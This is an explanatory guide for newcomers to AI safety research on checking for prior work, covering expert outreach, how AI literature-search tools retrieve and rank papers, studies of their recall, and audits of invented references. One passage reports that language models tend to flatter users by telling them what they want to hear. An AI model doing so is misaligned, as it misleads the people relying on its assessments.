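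For most newcomers, peer review comes too late to be the main check. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint before submission, when the project is largely finished. Finding reviewers may also take a while. In autumn 2026, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. Many fellowship projects wouldn't qualify, because the journal declines benchmark papers and interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

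The journal could suit a newcomer who finds that another field has already solved their problem. It doesn't always require strict novelty, and it welcomes work that translates or synthesises existing ideas if it gives readers real insight. Someone who planned to invent rules for correcting mistakes in a debate could instead explain which existing rules carry over to AI systems and prove what they guarantee.

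### What asking costs

Judging by the journal's proposed fees, a stranger who sends an expert a 20-page draft and asks for comments is requesting several hundred dollars' worth of work for free. Answering a request for one search term takes only a minute or two, but these requests add up if every fellow in a cohort writes to the same famous professor. Fellows working on related questions could send one joint message and share the answer.

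Newcomers also have unequal access to experts. A fellow at a large programme may share an office with someone who knows the right specialist, while a person taking an online course alone has to write to specialists without an introduction. Nanda's advice to get an introduction is good, but it mostly helps people who already have contacts. Programmes could reduce this gap by keeping a list of outside specialists who have agreed to answer one short question a month.

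Experts can also be wrong, and a beginner will find it hard to argue with them. If an expert says "that's known" and names a paper, the newcomer can easily check by comparing the paper's question and result with the planned project. If the expert doesn't name one, they may only be remembering something similar.

An expert's claim that a research direction is hopeless is harder to check. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, Krummel (2026) analysed a trial of a new form of peer review in which reviewers scored scientific quality and impact separately. Across 162 reviews, they agreed more about quality than about impact. The trial wasn't about alignment, but its results are a reason to give more weight to an expert who finds a flaw in a method than to one who thinks a topic won't lead anywhere. Experts also change their minds. Nanda was once very excited about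 completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now considers it "basically doomed". He tells readers who believe in a direction he criticises that he may be wrong.

The newcomer should ask the expert what people tried, why it failed and whether the obstacle is still there. An idea that failed in 2015 because computers were too slow may be worth another attempt, but an impossibility proof still applies if the new project meets its assumptions. For a long project, it may be worth asking a second expert without mentioning the first answer. The Alignment Journal plans a similar precaution, showing reviewers an AI-written report only after they have submitted their own so that it doesn't anchor their judgement.

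## How do AI literature tools search, and how are newcomers taught to use them?

A newcomer who can't reach an expert can ask a language model what terms another field uses, or have it run the whole search. An AI literature tool is any system that uses a language model to find, rank or summarise papers. Some search a fixed collection of papers. Deep-research tools run many searches by themselves, mostly on the open web, and write a report with citations.

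### What each tool searches

Many paper-search tools rely on Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers run by the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Ai2 also builds its own tools, including OpenScholar, which answers questions with cited passages. The librarian Gary Price (2025), in *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Introduces Ai2 Paper Finder*, dates OpenScholar to November 2024. Paper Finder came out in March 2025, and Ai2 has since folded it into Asta, a wider set of research tools launched that August. Consensus is older and launched in September 2022, according to HostingAdvice's *Consensus AI Search Engine for Academic Papers*.

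| Tool | Available since | Where it searches (late 2026) | Text it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | By 2022 | 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed | Full text if accessible, otherwise title and abstract |
| Consensus | September 2022 | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and its own crawl of scholarly sites | Abstracts and open-access full text; subscriptions at some libraries |
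| Undermind | By early 2024 | Semantic Scholar | Titles, abstracts and available full text |
| OpenScholar | November 2024 | 45 million open-access papers at launch | Full text |
| Paper Finder, now in Asta | March 2025 | Semantic Scholar | Abstracts and open-access full text |
| Google Deep Research | December 2024 | Open web | Pages it can open |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Open web | Pages it can open |
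| Anthropic Research | April 2025 | Open web | Pages it can open |

Two people using the same tool may be searching different text. Elicit can use the full text of a subscription paper only if the user has the Elicit browser extension and a subscription to the journal. The TMC Library, which serves the Texas Medical Center, has a version of Consensus that also searches the library's subscriptions, but the version at Oklahoma State University Library doesn't. A fellow with no university account will mostly search abstracts and open-access papers.

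Elicit leaves out books, dissertations and non-academic publications, so it doesn't cover the Alignment Forum or Walton and Krabbe's 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, which supplied much of the vocabulary for research on persuasion dialogues. Elicit supports its claim of broad coverage with a 2025 study of 1,249 papers from clinical guidelines, over 98% of which were in both OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. That result is reassuring for medicine, but it's weak evidence that Elicit covers workshop papers on argumentation from the 1990s.

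The three deep-research tools can find forum posts and use files or accounts that the user connects, but they can often read only the abstract of a paywalled paper. They are also changing quickly. In April 2026 the newsletter The Rundown AI (2026) described Deep Research Max, a new version of Google's tool that runs overnight and costs roughly $2 to $5 per report.

The two kinds of tool are becoming harder to tell apart. Ai2 now gives other developers' AI agents free access to its Semantic Scholar index, according to AIwire (2025), and Undermind offers a connection to Claude and ChatGPT (*AI built for scientific literature*). A deep-research report may therefore draw partly on Semantic Scholar, so users should check which sources it used.

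### From a question to a pile of candidates

Ai2 has described in unusual detail how Paper Finder works, and most other paper-search tools work in a broadly similar way. Suppose a newcomer types "papers on how AI debaters can retract a claim". A language model first splits the request into parts, such as the topic, any author or year, and words like "recent" or "classic" that affect the ranking. It then rewrites the topic in several ways and searches with each version.

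The search can already miss the older work at this stage. If all the rewritten queries mention AI debaters, they will mostly return papers on AI debate. Even a model that can produce the phrase "persuasion dialogue" may not use it, because nothing in the request suggests including papers about people or older software agents. Singapore Management University Libraries notes that Undermind's chat asks users about the scope of their search before it starts. This helps if the user mentions other fields.

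Ai2 listed several kinds of request that Paper Finder handled badly at launch, including requests from users who don't know the right vocabulary, very long, rambling descriptions, and requests with exclusions, such as fairness papers that do not discuss race or gender. So a newcomer who wants older work is better off naming another field than typing "not about AI safety".

The system then retrieves papers, usually by keyword and by embedding. A keyword search scores a paper by how often it contains the words in the query, and gives rare words more weight than common ones, so "retraction" would count for more than "argument". A paper that uses none of the query's words scores zero, however relevant it is.

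An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. A trained model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system computes one for the query, q, and compares it with the stored one for each paper, p, often by the formula

similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), a paper on withdrawing claims in a dialogue is (0.8, 0.6), and a paper on training chatbots to argue is (1, 0). All three have length one, so the similarities are 0.96 and 0.6, and the dialogue paper comes first even if it shares no words with the query.

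Elicit's *AI for scientific research* tells users that they don't need to know all the right keywords with this kind of search. This is partly true. Embeddings handle ordinary synonyms well, such as "withdraw" and "retract", but they are less reliable when two fields describe the same idea through different examples, because the model may have seen few texts that connect the two. Some embedding models for papers learn from citations and treat a paper as similar to the ones it cites, so fields that never cite each other can also end up with dissimilar embeddings. Ai2's admission about vocabulary deserves more weight than Elicit's claim, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. But the admission dates from March 2025, and Paper Finder has changed since.

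A paper with a fairly high similarity score can still be dropped, because the system keeps only the closest matches, perhaps a few hundred, and papers written in the user's own terms tend to fill those places. Results also depend on which text is indexed. Paper Finder searches three embedding collections for short passages, some only a sentence long, which helps when the relevant point is in the middle of a paper. A tool that has only the abstract will miss it. When a user raised this in the comments on Product Hunt's *Undermind YC S24*, one of Undermind's makers replied that abstracts were enough for the vast majority of topics. Checks for prior work are more likely than most searches to be an exception, because researchers often leave baselines and failed variants out of the abstract.

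Paper Finder handles requests for one specific paper, such as "the AlphaGeometry paper", differently. It searches for sentences that contain the name and a citation, and finds the paper that most of them cite. It also has a language model guess the title, then checks that the paper exists in Semantic Scholar. The check guards against invented titles, but Paper Finder can still repeat a common mistake, such as crediting activation patching to the wrong paper.

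### Judging, chaining and summarising

A language model then judges each candidate paper from its title, abstract and retrieved passages, along with any retrieved passages from papers that cite it. Ai2 found that the results improved a lot when the model first split the request into criteria and scored each one. For the request about AI debaters, the criteria might be "AI systems", "debate" and "retracting a claim". Henry Prakken's 2006 article on persuasion dialogue would score well on the last two but could fail the first, even though it may be what the newcomer needs. Leaving "AI" out of the request removes that criterion.

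An early version of Undermind sorted candidate papers in a similar way, using GPT-4 to put each into one of three categories. One category was for closely related papers that were slightly off topic. Work from another field may well end up there, so that category is worth checking.

Judging every candidate paper with a language model is slow and expensive, so Paper Finder has to choose which to judge first. Ai2 treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The system takes a few papers from each source, such as one rewritten query or one set of citations, and then takes more from the sources that have produced relevant papers. This saves many model calls when one source is clearly best. But the system could take too few papers from a query that uses another field's terms if the first few happen to be irrelevant.

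Paper Finder then uses the best papers found so far to write new queries, and follows their citations in both directions, much as in Wohlin's procedure. This can find papers that the first round missed, but it can also take the search deeper into the same group of papers, because it starts from those that best matched the original wording.

After several rounds, the search stops when it has found enough relevant papers or looked at too many candidates. It counts relevant papers without requiring that they come from different fields, so a search on a popular alignment topic could find enough before it reaches any papers on argumentation.

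The final ranking combines relevance with other qualities and favors recent and highly cited papers. This suits someone catching up with a field, but in a prior-work check it can push an obscure 1997 paper to the bottom of a long list, where few people will look. Words such as "early" or "classic" change the weighting, so a separate request for early papers is worth the extra minute.

At launch, Paper Finder ran by default in a fast mode with fewer papers, no rewritten queries and no follow-up rounds. To get the full search, which took two or three minutes, users had to ask it to "work harder" or request an extensive set of papers. Ai2's *find literature*, a more recent set of instructions for AI agents, recommends the full version for sessions focused on literature, with repeated searches and a step that checks the results. Consensus also defaults to a lighter search. At the TMC Library,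 it analyses 20 papers per question, and users get 50 "Deep searches" a month, which are more intensive.

Some tools then write a report, which leaves out more papers. Ai2, comparing Paper Finder with its summary-writing tool ScholarQA, notes that a summary can mention one prominent paper from an area and neglect the others. That suits a reader who wants an overview, but a newcomer checking for earlier work may need one of the omitted papers, so the full list is safer.

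### How the losses add up

Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose retrieval brings in 60% of the relevant papers, the system passes 80% of those to the language model, the model recognises 90% of what it gets, and the report mentions 80% of what remains. These rates are invented, but the multiplication works for any set of them:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35

If 20 relevant papers exist, the report mentions about seven. Each step looks fine on its own, and the user sees seven good papers with no sign that another 13 exist.

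Reading the full list instead of the report raises the share of relevant papers a reader sees to about 43%, or nearly nine papers. Better search terms help more. If they raise the retrieval rate from 60% to 90%, the report mentions about 52%, or ten papers. For work that uses different terms, the retrieval rate might be only 10%, and the report would then mention fewer than 6% of the relevant papers, even if every later step worked as well as before. A better language model can't evaluate a paper the search never retrieved, though it may help by generating better queries.

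Only measurement can show how closely real tools match these rates. But the calculation suggests that newcomers will usually gain more from spending ten minutes on search terms than on the wording of the summary.

### What mentors and libraries teach

In his September 2025 guide, Neel Nanda advises newcomers to use the best language models they can afford and to run deep-research tools regularly throughout a project. He warned that the advice would soon be out of date, and newer models have since replaced the ones he recommended, but the habits he teaches still work with the new ones.

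One habit is to put papers in the model's context, the text supplied along with a question. Language models are much more useful when given the relevant paper than when they rely on what they retained from training. For a literature search, Nanda suggests supplying a starting paper or some literature reviews. This works well within a field, but reviews from a single field can limit the search to that field's vocabulary. Someone looking for older work in another field could also supply a survey from that field.

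If newcomers are worried about invented claims, Nanda suggests asking the model for supporting quotations and checking that they are real. He admits he often doesn't bother, because the leading models have become pretty good. That seems reasonable for everyday reading, but when a paper might end a project, it is worth taking a minute to check the quotations.

Nanda also teaches prompts that counter flattery. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so he words the prompt to make it seem that the user wants criticism. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggested telling the model that a friend sent the text and will be sad if the model holds back. In a harsher version, the user calls the writer a moron. He warned that the results can be brutal, and said that feedback on one of his own blog posts included a section headed "Air of Arrogance".

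A newcomer can adapt this to checking novelty. Asking "Is my idea new?" invites a yes. A better prompt might be: "Someone claims this idea is new. I think it has been done before. Find the papers that come closest, and say exactly what each one did." The model may then agree too readily and present a loosely related paper as a precedent. In a prior-work check, this error is better than a false assurance of novelty because it gives the newcomer a paper to check.

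For important questions, Nanda asks several models, then gives all the answers to one model to compare and merge. He reasons that a point in more than one answer is probably not invented. This is good advice for checking facts, but in a search for papers, one that only a single model mentions may be the most useful result. The newcomer should therefore keep every paper that any model lists, then check that each one exists. If every model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no paper exists, because the models may all have searched with the same words.

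He doesn't expect newcomers to read everything a tool finds, since summaries are enough for them to learn roughly what exists. But he wants them to read a paper properly if it seems very relevant.

University libraries teach what each tool covers, which Nanda's guide largely skips. Bentley University's *What is Consensus AI* lists the sources behind Consensus and warns that it is no substitute for searching library databases. The TMC Library tells users that the tool doesn't replace their own synthesis of the research. Libraries have some interest in defending the databases they pay for, but the warning is consistent with the gaps in coverage.

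SMU Libraries says that Consensus, Undermind and Elicit generally use the same open sources, particularly OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, so checking one tool with another may mean searching mostly the same papers. Suppose two tools each find 35% of the relevant papers. If their misses are independent, together they find about 58%. If both depend on an index that holds only 70% of the relevant papers, the total falls to about 53%, and adding more tools that use the same index can't raise it above 70%.

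Google Scholar has its own index, which makes it a good second choice. But it shows at most 1,000 results and lacks powerful search features, according to SMU Libraries' *Google Scholar vs AI Academic Search*. For precise searches with "and", "or" and "not", the guide recommends Lens.org or OpenAlex, although these have less full text to search.

### A protocol for a newcomer

Taken together, the advice and the weak points of the tools suggest a procedure that takes about two hours, most of it spent reading.

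1. Restate the question without jargon, in one or two sentences. A longer description may confuse the search.
2. Ask a language model for the disciplines that have studied the question, their terms, and a textbook or survey for each. Check the terms there, because the model may have invented some of them.
3. Search a paper-search tool in its most thorough mode, once with the plain question and once with each discipline's terms. Separate searches stop the papers from one field from crowding out the others. Look through the full list, including the papers marked as partly relevant.
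4. Repeat the best searches in a tool with a different index. Google Scholar is a good choice for older papers, and a deep-research tool is better for forum posts.
5. Open every paper that affects the decision, and read the passage that matters. If the paper is behind a paywall, look for a free copy or write to the authors.
6. Keep a log while searching.

For the first two steps, the newcomer interested in AI debate can reuse the opening two sentences of the email to an argumentation researcher.

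The log can be a simple table. These entries are invented:

| Date | Tool and mode | Query | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Asta, thorough | When may a speaker withdraw a claim in an argument? | 9 relevant, all on language models | Ask for other fields' terms |
| 5 October | Google Scholar | "persuasion dialogue" retraction | 6 relevant, 1 survey | Read the survey, follow its references |
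| 6 October | Deep-research tool | Forum posts on debaters correcting mistakes | 2 posts, 1 dead link | Read both, look for the missing post |

The first row shows why a log is useful. The newcomer found nine relevant papers but can see from the log that they all come from one field, so the search was less successful than it first seemed. A mentor can spot this in a few seconds and suggest a missing term, which is much easier than judging a bare claim that nobody has done the project before.

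The tool's name and the date belong in the log because the same query may give different results a month later, after an update to the index or the model. If the newcomer finds nothing, they can also use the log to limit their claim to what they searched, as in "Three tools found no earlier work under these eight terms in October 2026." Another person can check and extend that claim.

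## How often do the AI tools miss or misreport relevant papers?

If three tools find no earlier work, that result is only as reliable as the tools. They can miss a relevant paper, cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain. Invented papers get the most attention, but a newcomer can usually catch one in a minute by trying to open it. Missed papers do the most damage to a prior-work check because nothing in the tool's output shows that they are missing.

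### Missed papers

Researchers usually test a tool by having it repeat a search that experts have already done, then counting how many of the papers the experts found it also finds. *Lacuna* (June 2026) includes one of the newest of these tests, which had deep-research agents write reports on the topics of 25 machine learning surveys and compared the papers they cited with each survey's reference list. The surveys cite roughly 140 papers on average, while the agents cited about 6 to 16. Even if all 16 were in the survey, recall would be only 11%.

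Recall is therefore low partly because the reports are short. The same is true of the older test on which this one is based. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected reports on 100 survey topics in July 2025. OpenAI's deep-research tool, then using o3, had a recall of 3.3%, and Google's, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 3.6%. But OpenAI's reports cited only about ten papers each, against 153 in the average survey, so their recall could not have been much above 6.5%. Google's reports cited three times as many papers but found hardly any more of the ones the experts had chosen. Both companies have since released newer models, but the *Lacuna* agents, at least one of which used the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash, still cited few papers.

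*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what a newcomer needs, because the task is to write a related-work section. The researchers gave each system the abstracts of 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025 and let it search only arXiv, with later papers filtered out. A language model marked which of the papers' original references were important, meaning that another paper could not easily replace them. OpenAI's tool, still using o3, did best and found 18.7% of these. Searching the web instead of arXiv didn't help much. The researchers' own system scored 15.2% with arXiv, 16.0% with one commercial web-search service and 7.0% with another. These figures are rough, since the model and a group of PhD students agreed on which references were important only about 66% of the time.

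OpenScholar found less than 1% of the important references in the same test, but this is weak evidence about the tool people use, because it ran with a different language model and without its own index of papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) introduced a separate, expert-made benchmark in *OpenScholar*. Patel and colleagues warn that such benchmarks go out of date and can leak into the data used to train newer models.

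The most informative test of a paper-search tool is Lau and Golder's (2025) *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. In February and March 2025, they put the questions from four recent health reviews to Elicit, using its paid Review mode, which picks the 500 papers closest to the question and then screens them against criteria the user can edit. Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the reviewers' own searches. Its recall ranged from 25.5% for a review of the economics of exercise programmes to 69.2% for one on fertility treatment.

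Their counts also show where Elicit lost papers. The four reviews included 195 studies, and Elicit missed 125 of them:

| What happened to the study | Studies | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched | 15 | 12% |
| In Semantic Scholar, but not among the 500 papers picked | 76 | 61% |
| Among the 500, but screened out | 34 | 27% |

Elicit has since added OpenAlex and PubMed, and its collection has grown from 126 million papers to 138 million. A larger index could have recovered at most 15 of the 125 missed studies, so better ranking would help much more. Users who looked through all 500 candidates themselves would have found the 34 studies that Elicit screened out, raising overall recall from 39% to 56%. At 15 seconds a title, that takes about two hours per review.

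Some of the screening errors were basic. Elicit accepted nine studies published before 2015 although the criteria excluded them. It also treated two copies of one paper as separate studies, then accepted one and rejected the other.

Lau and Golder were impressed by Elicit's precision, which averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. The comparison overstates Elicit's advantage because its figure counts only papers that had passed its screening, while the figure for the original searches counts every paper the reviewers had to screen. Of Elicit's 500 candidates per review, only about 6% are known to have been eligible. Elicit saved work mainly by screening papers, but it also rejected 34 relevant ones at that stage.

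Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, including four fertility trials that neither of the two main medical databases listed. It is therefore useful as a second search, but its recall is too low for it to be the only one.

An earlier test suggests that Elicit improved between 2023 and 2025. Lau and Golder describe a study by Bernard and colleagues, who found in April 2023 that Elicit returned 3 of the 17 studies in a review, or 18%. By the same measure, the 2025 results were between 24% and 67%. The topics differed, so changes to the tool may not account for all of the gain. The version available in late 2026 may well be better still.

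General chatbots seem to do worse when people use them to design searches. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a 2025 systematic review, covers three studies of this, in which recall ranged from 4% to 32% and averaged 13%.

All these tests count papers across a whole topic, but a prior-work check can depend on one paper. A tool with 40% recall might find the closest paper more than 40% of the time, because that paper resembles the query most. But if the closest paper uses another field's terms, the tool might rarely find it.

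### References that do not exist

Invented references now appear in papers at the main AI conferences despite peer review. Three audits cover conferences held in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used an automatic pipeline that looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) matched titles against databases, then checked every suspicious case by hand. The company GPTZero ran its own tool for detecting invented references on most of the papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*).

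| Audit | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | At least two likely invented references | About 5% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference | At least one, checked by hand | 154 papers, or 3.7% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | At least one confirmed | 51 papers, or about 1% |

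The two NeurIPS figures differ a lot, even though the audit with the higher figure used a stricter threshold of two references per paper. GPTZero presents its 100 confirmed cases as a minimum, while Russinovich and colleagues count references that are only likely to be invented and include real titles with largely wrong authors. The EMNLP figure is the most reliable because people checked each case, but it is also a minimum, since the researchers looked mainly at references to arXiv or language-processing conferences. Across the three conferences they covered, the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

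The rise continued into 2026, at least in medicine. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million papers. One paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited work that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references to real papers. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors and obscure sources, so the researchers counted as invented only the increase in unmatched references since language models became common. By August 2025, this increase came to 0.39% of references on arXiv. On affected arXiv papers, the last author had published 62% fewer earlier papers than on comparable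 ones, and the rate of invented references fell sharply as teams grew. These findings are particularly relevant to a fellow writing a first paper alone.

Some invented references may come from Google Scholar or reference managers rather than directly from a chatbot, since Sakai and colleagues note that these can also contain false entries. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them, according to a summary by Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University Libraries.

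How often a model invents references depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* combines six early studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and older versions, in which the models invented 51% of 732 references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* later tested GPT-4o on mental health topics and found that it invented 19.9% of 176 references. Tools that take papers from an index should invent far fewer.

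In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 documents with systems including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, and found more invalid references when the prompt had stricter citation requirements. The sample is small, but it still seems wise to ask for whatever papers exist instead of demanding a set number, such as 20.

Neel Nanda's habit of asking several models has better support. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. References that only one model gives are still worth keeping, but they need the most careful checking.

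Automatic reference checkers can help, but many raise too many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on a large set of real and false reference entries, and they wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real ones. In results from September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of false entries without looking anything up, but in a paper with 39 real references and one invented one, it would also flag about six of the real ones. In results from May, GPT-5.1 with access to databases caught 97% of false entries but would flag about 19 of the 39 real ones, because it tended to reject an entry as soon as one lookup failed. The checker with the fewest false alarms only tested whether an entry's permanent identifier worked, and it missed 78% of the false entries.

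Conference organisers need these tools because they have thousands of papers to screen. ICLR, another machine learning conference, used one in 2026 and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. But a newcomer with 40 references can open all of them in under an hour, and will already have opened the important ones when checking for prior work.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

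A reference can pass all these checks even though the paper doesn't say what the report claims. Li and colleagues had a language model find the most relevant passage in each source and compare it with the report. In July 2025, 79% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports matched their sources, as did 73% in Google's. OpenAI's reports averaged 88 cited statements, so about 19 per report would not have matched.

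Patel and colleagues got a much worse result for OpenAI's tool. Only 40% of its citations supported even one claim in their sentence, and the cited sources fully supported just 14% of sentences. The two tests differ in their topics, their sources and how they decide that a source supports a claim, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Both also relied on language models as judges. Both found that unsupported claims were common in mid-2025.

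Better design can fix much of this. The researchers' own system filtered and ranked its sources before writing, and scored 94% on the measure where OpenAI's tool scored 40%. It used GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both released within about a month of o3. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand and estimated that human authors score about 90%, so some bad citations are normal in published papers too.

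In a prior-work check, a newcomer may drop a good project because an AI tool wrongly reports that someone has already done it, or carry on because the tool describes a very similar paper as being about something else. Reading the relevant passage in the paper prevents both mistakes, but people are less likely to read a paper that the tool has made sound irrelevant.

### What a null result is worth

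A search that finds no existing work should make a newcomer more confident that the question is open. How much more confident depends on the tool's recall, meaning the chance that it finds a matching paper if one exists.

Imagine 100 projects, of which 50 repeat an existing paper. A search with a recall of 0.7 finds the paper in 35 cases and misses it in 15. It also finds nothing for the 50 projects that really are new. So it returns 65 null results, and 15 of them, or 23%, are wrong. With a recall of 0.4, it misses 30 papers and returns 80 null results, of which about 38% are wrong. In general, if p is the chance beforehand that a matching paper exists and r is the recall, the chance that one exists after a null result is

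p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

In the 2025 test, Elicit found on average about 40% of the relevant papers. If that rate applied to a newcomer's question, and the newcomer initially saw a 50% chance that a matching paper existed, a search that found nothing would lower that chance only to 38%.

The researcher's estimate before searching matters as much as the tool. Someone planning an obvious change to a popular paper might put the chance that it has already been done at 80%. If a search with a recall of 0.4 finds nothing, the chance is still 71%. For an unusual idea that starts at 10%, the same result lowers the chance to 6%.

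A second search helps if it is likely to find different papers. If there is an even chance that someone has already done the work, and two independent searches with a recall of 0.4 both find nothing, that chance falls to about 26%. In a 480-hour fellowship where repeating existing work wastes half the time, running the second search after the first finds nothing would save 36 hours on average. Even for the unusual idea, the second search would save about six hours, so it is worth doing if it takes an hour or two. Repeating the same query in another tool that uses the same index would save much less.

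### Estimating what two searches missed

When two searches find papers, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how many relevant papers both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose one search finds 12 relevant papers, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second search found six of the first search's 12 papers, so its recall is about half. If its 10 papers are half of the total, there are about 20 relevant papers. This estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, or 12 × 10 / 6. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different papers, so both searches missed about four. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and an overlap of five would have given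 24.

The same calculation works for the four reviews in Lau and Golder's study:

| Review | Original search | Elicit | Both | Estimated total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 56 | 16 | 14 | 64 | 6 |
| Exercise programmes | 50 | 13 | 12 | 54 | 3 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 54 | 2 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 16 | 12 | 55 | 10 |

By these estimates, the original searches found between 75% and 92% of the eligible studies. The published figures of 91% to 98% are higher because they leave out any study that both searches missed.

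The method assumes that finding a paper in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This is rarely true of two literature searches, since both tend to find papers with many citations and familiar words in the title. The searches then overlap more than the method assumes, which makes its estimate too low.

The estimate can be far too low if both searches miss the same kinds of papers. Suppose that besides the 20 papers in the example, another 20 use a different field's terms, and neither search includes those terms. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 20 papers with four unseen, when there are actually 40 with 24 unseen. The estimate covers only papers that at least one of the searches had some chance of finding.

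A newcomer should therefore make the two searches as different as possible, with different words, a different index and perhaps a different person. If each search finds ten papers and the lists don't overlap, the formula fails because it divides by zero. The lack of overlap usually means the searches have reached separate groups of papers, and there are probably many more to find.

### When a model says an idea is new

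Some newcomers skip the list of papers and ask a model whether their idea is new. To answer correctly, the model has to find the closest paper and recognise that it describes the same idea, perhaps in different words.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had experts look for the sources of research documents written by language models. The experts found significant plagiarism, and the automatic detectors the researchers tried did not detect it adequately. In some of the cases studied closely, borrowed ideas had already passed several layers of filtering and expert review. So a reader who finds a proposal original may not know the paper it resembles. The risk is greatest for a newcomer who has a model suggest an idea and then asks a model whether anyone has had it before.

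A checker's verdict that an idea is new can be weak evidence, as a rough calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose a checker finds the matching paper 60% of the time and, when it does, recognises the match 80% of the time. It then detects 48% of repeated ideas. If half the ideas checked are new and the checker never rejects a new one, an idea it calls "new" still has a 34% chance of having been done already. If it instead wrongly rejects 30% of new ideas, a verdict of "done before" is right only about 62% of the time. If real checkers make both kinds of error this often, a list of the closest papers is more useful than a verdict.

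## Do the AI tools find older work from outside AI safety?

The recall tests covered so far used health reviews and fairly recent computer science. An alignment researcher may instead miss a 1997 article in a logic journal, a book chapter or a thesis. There are good reasons to expect AI tools to miss more of this work, but the evidence for some of those reasons is thin, and results from mathematics suggest otherwise.

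### Papers a tool can't open

A tool can miss older work before it ranks any results. Elicit, for example, leaves out books and dissertations. Software has to convert scanned papers to text, and a poor conversion can garble the terms and formulas that a search needs. If a paper is behind a paywall, the tool may have only the abstract, and some old papers don't have one. In the 2025 test of Elicit on health reviews, gaps in the index caused 12% of the misses. The share could well be higher for old work from small fields, but there seem to be no figures for that or for the effect of scanning.

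*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also looked at which real papers ten models cited. Between 77% and 92% were open access, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of the published literature. At those rates, a model was about three to ten times as likely to cite a given open paper as a given closed one. This may be because models see more open papers in training. But access may explain only part of the gap, because the cited papers were also unusually popular, with median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in those fields.

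### Famous papers and obscure ones

The preference for popular papers shows up in every study of this kind. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the reference lists from 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a paper for each citation in the introduction. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap was especially wide for references from 1988 or earlier. GPT-4 was also more likely to invent a paper when the original reference was little known.

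A model may have learned a lot about an old paper if later writers keep mentioning it. It would probably name Phan Minh Dung's influential 1995 paper on argumentation more readily than a little-cited article on when a speaker may retract a claim.

The evidence on age conflicts. GPT-4's suggestions were older than the machine learning authors' own references. But in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o generated 274,951 references for 10,000 papers across many fields, and these tended to be more recent than the papers' own references. Both results could be right. Machine learning papers cite very new work, including some published after GPT-4's training data ended, so a model's suggestions look old by comparison. Similar suggestions look new in slower fields, where papers cite older work.

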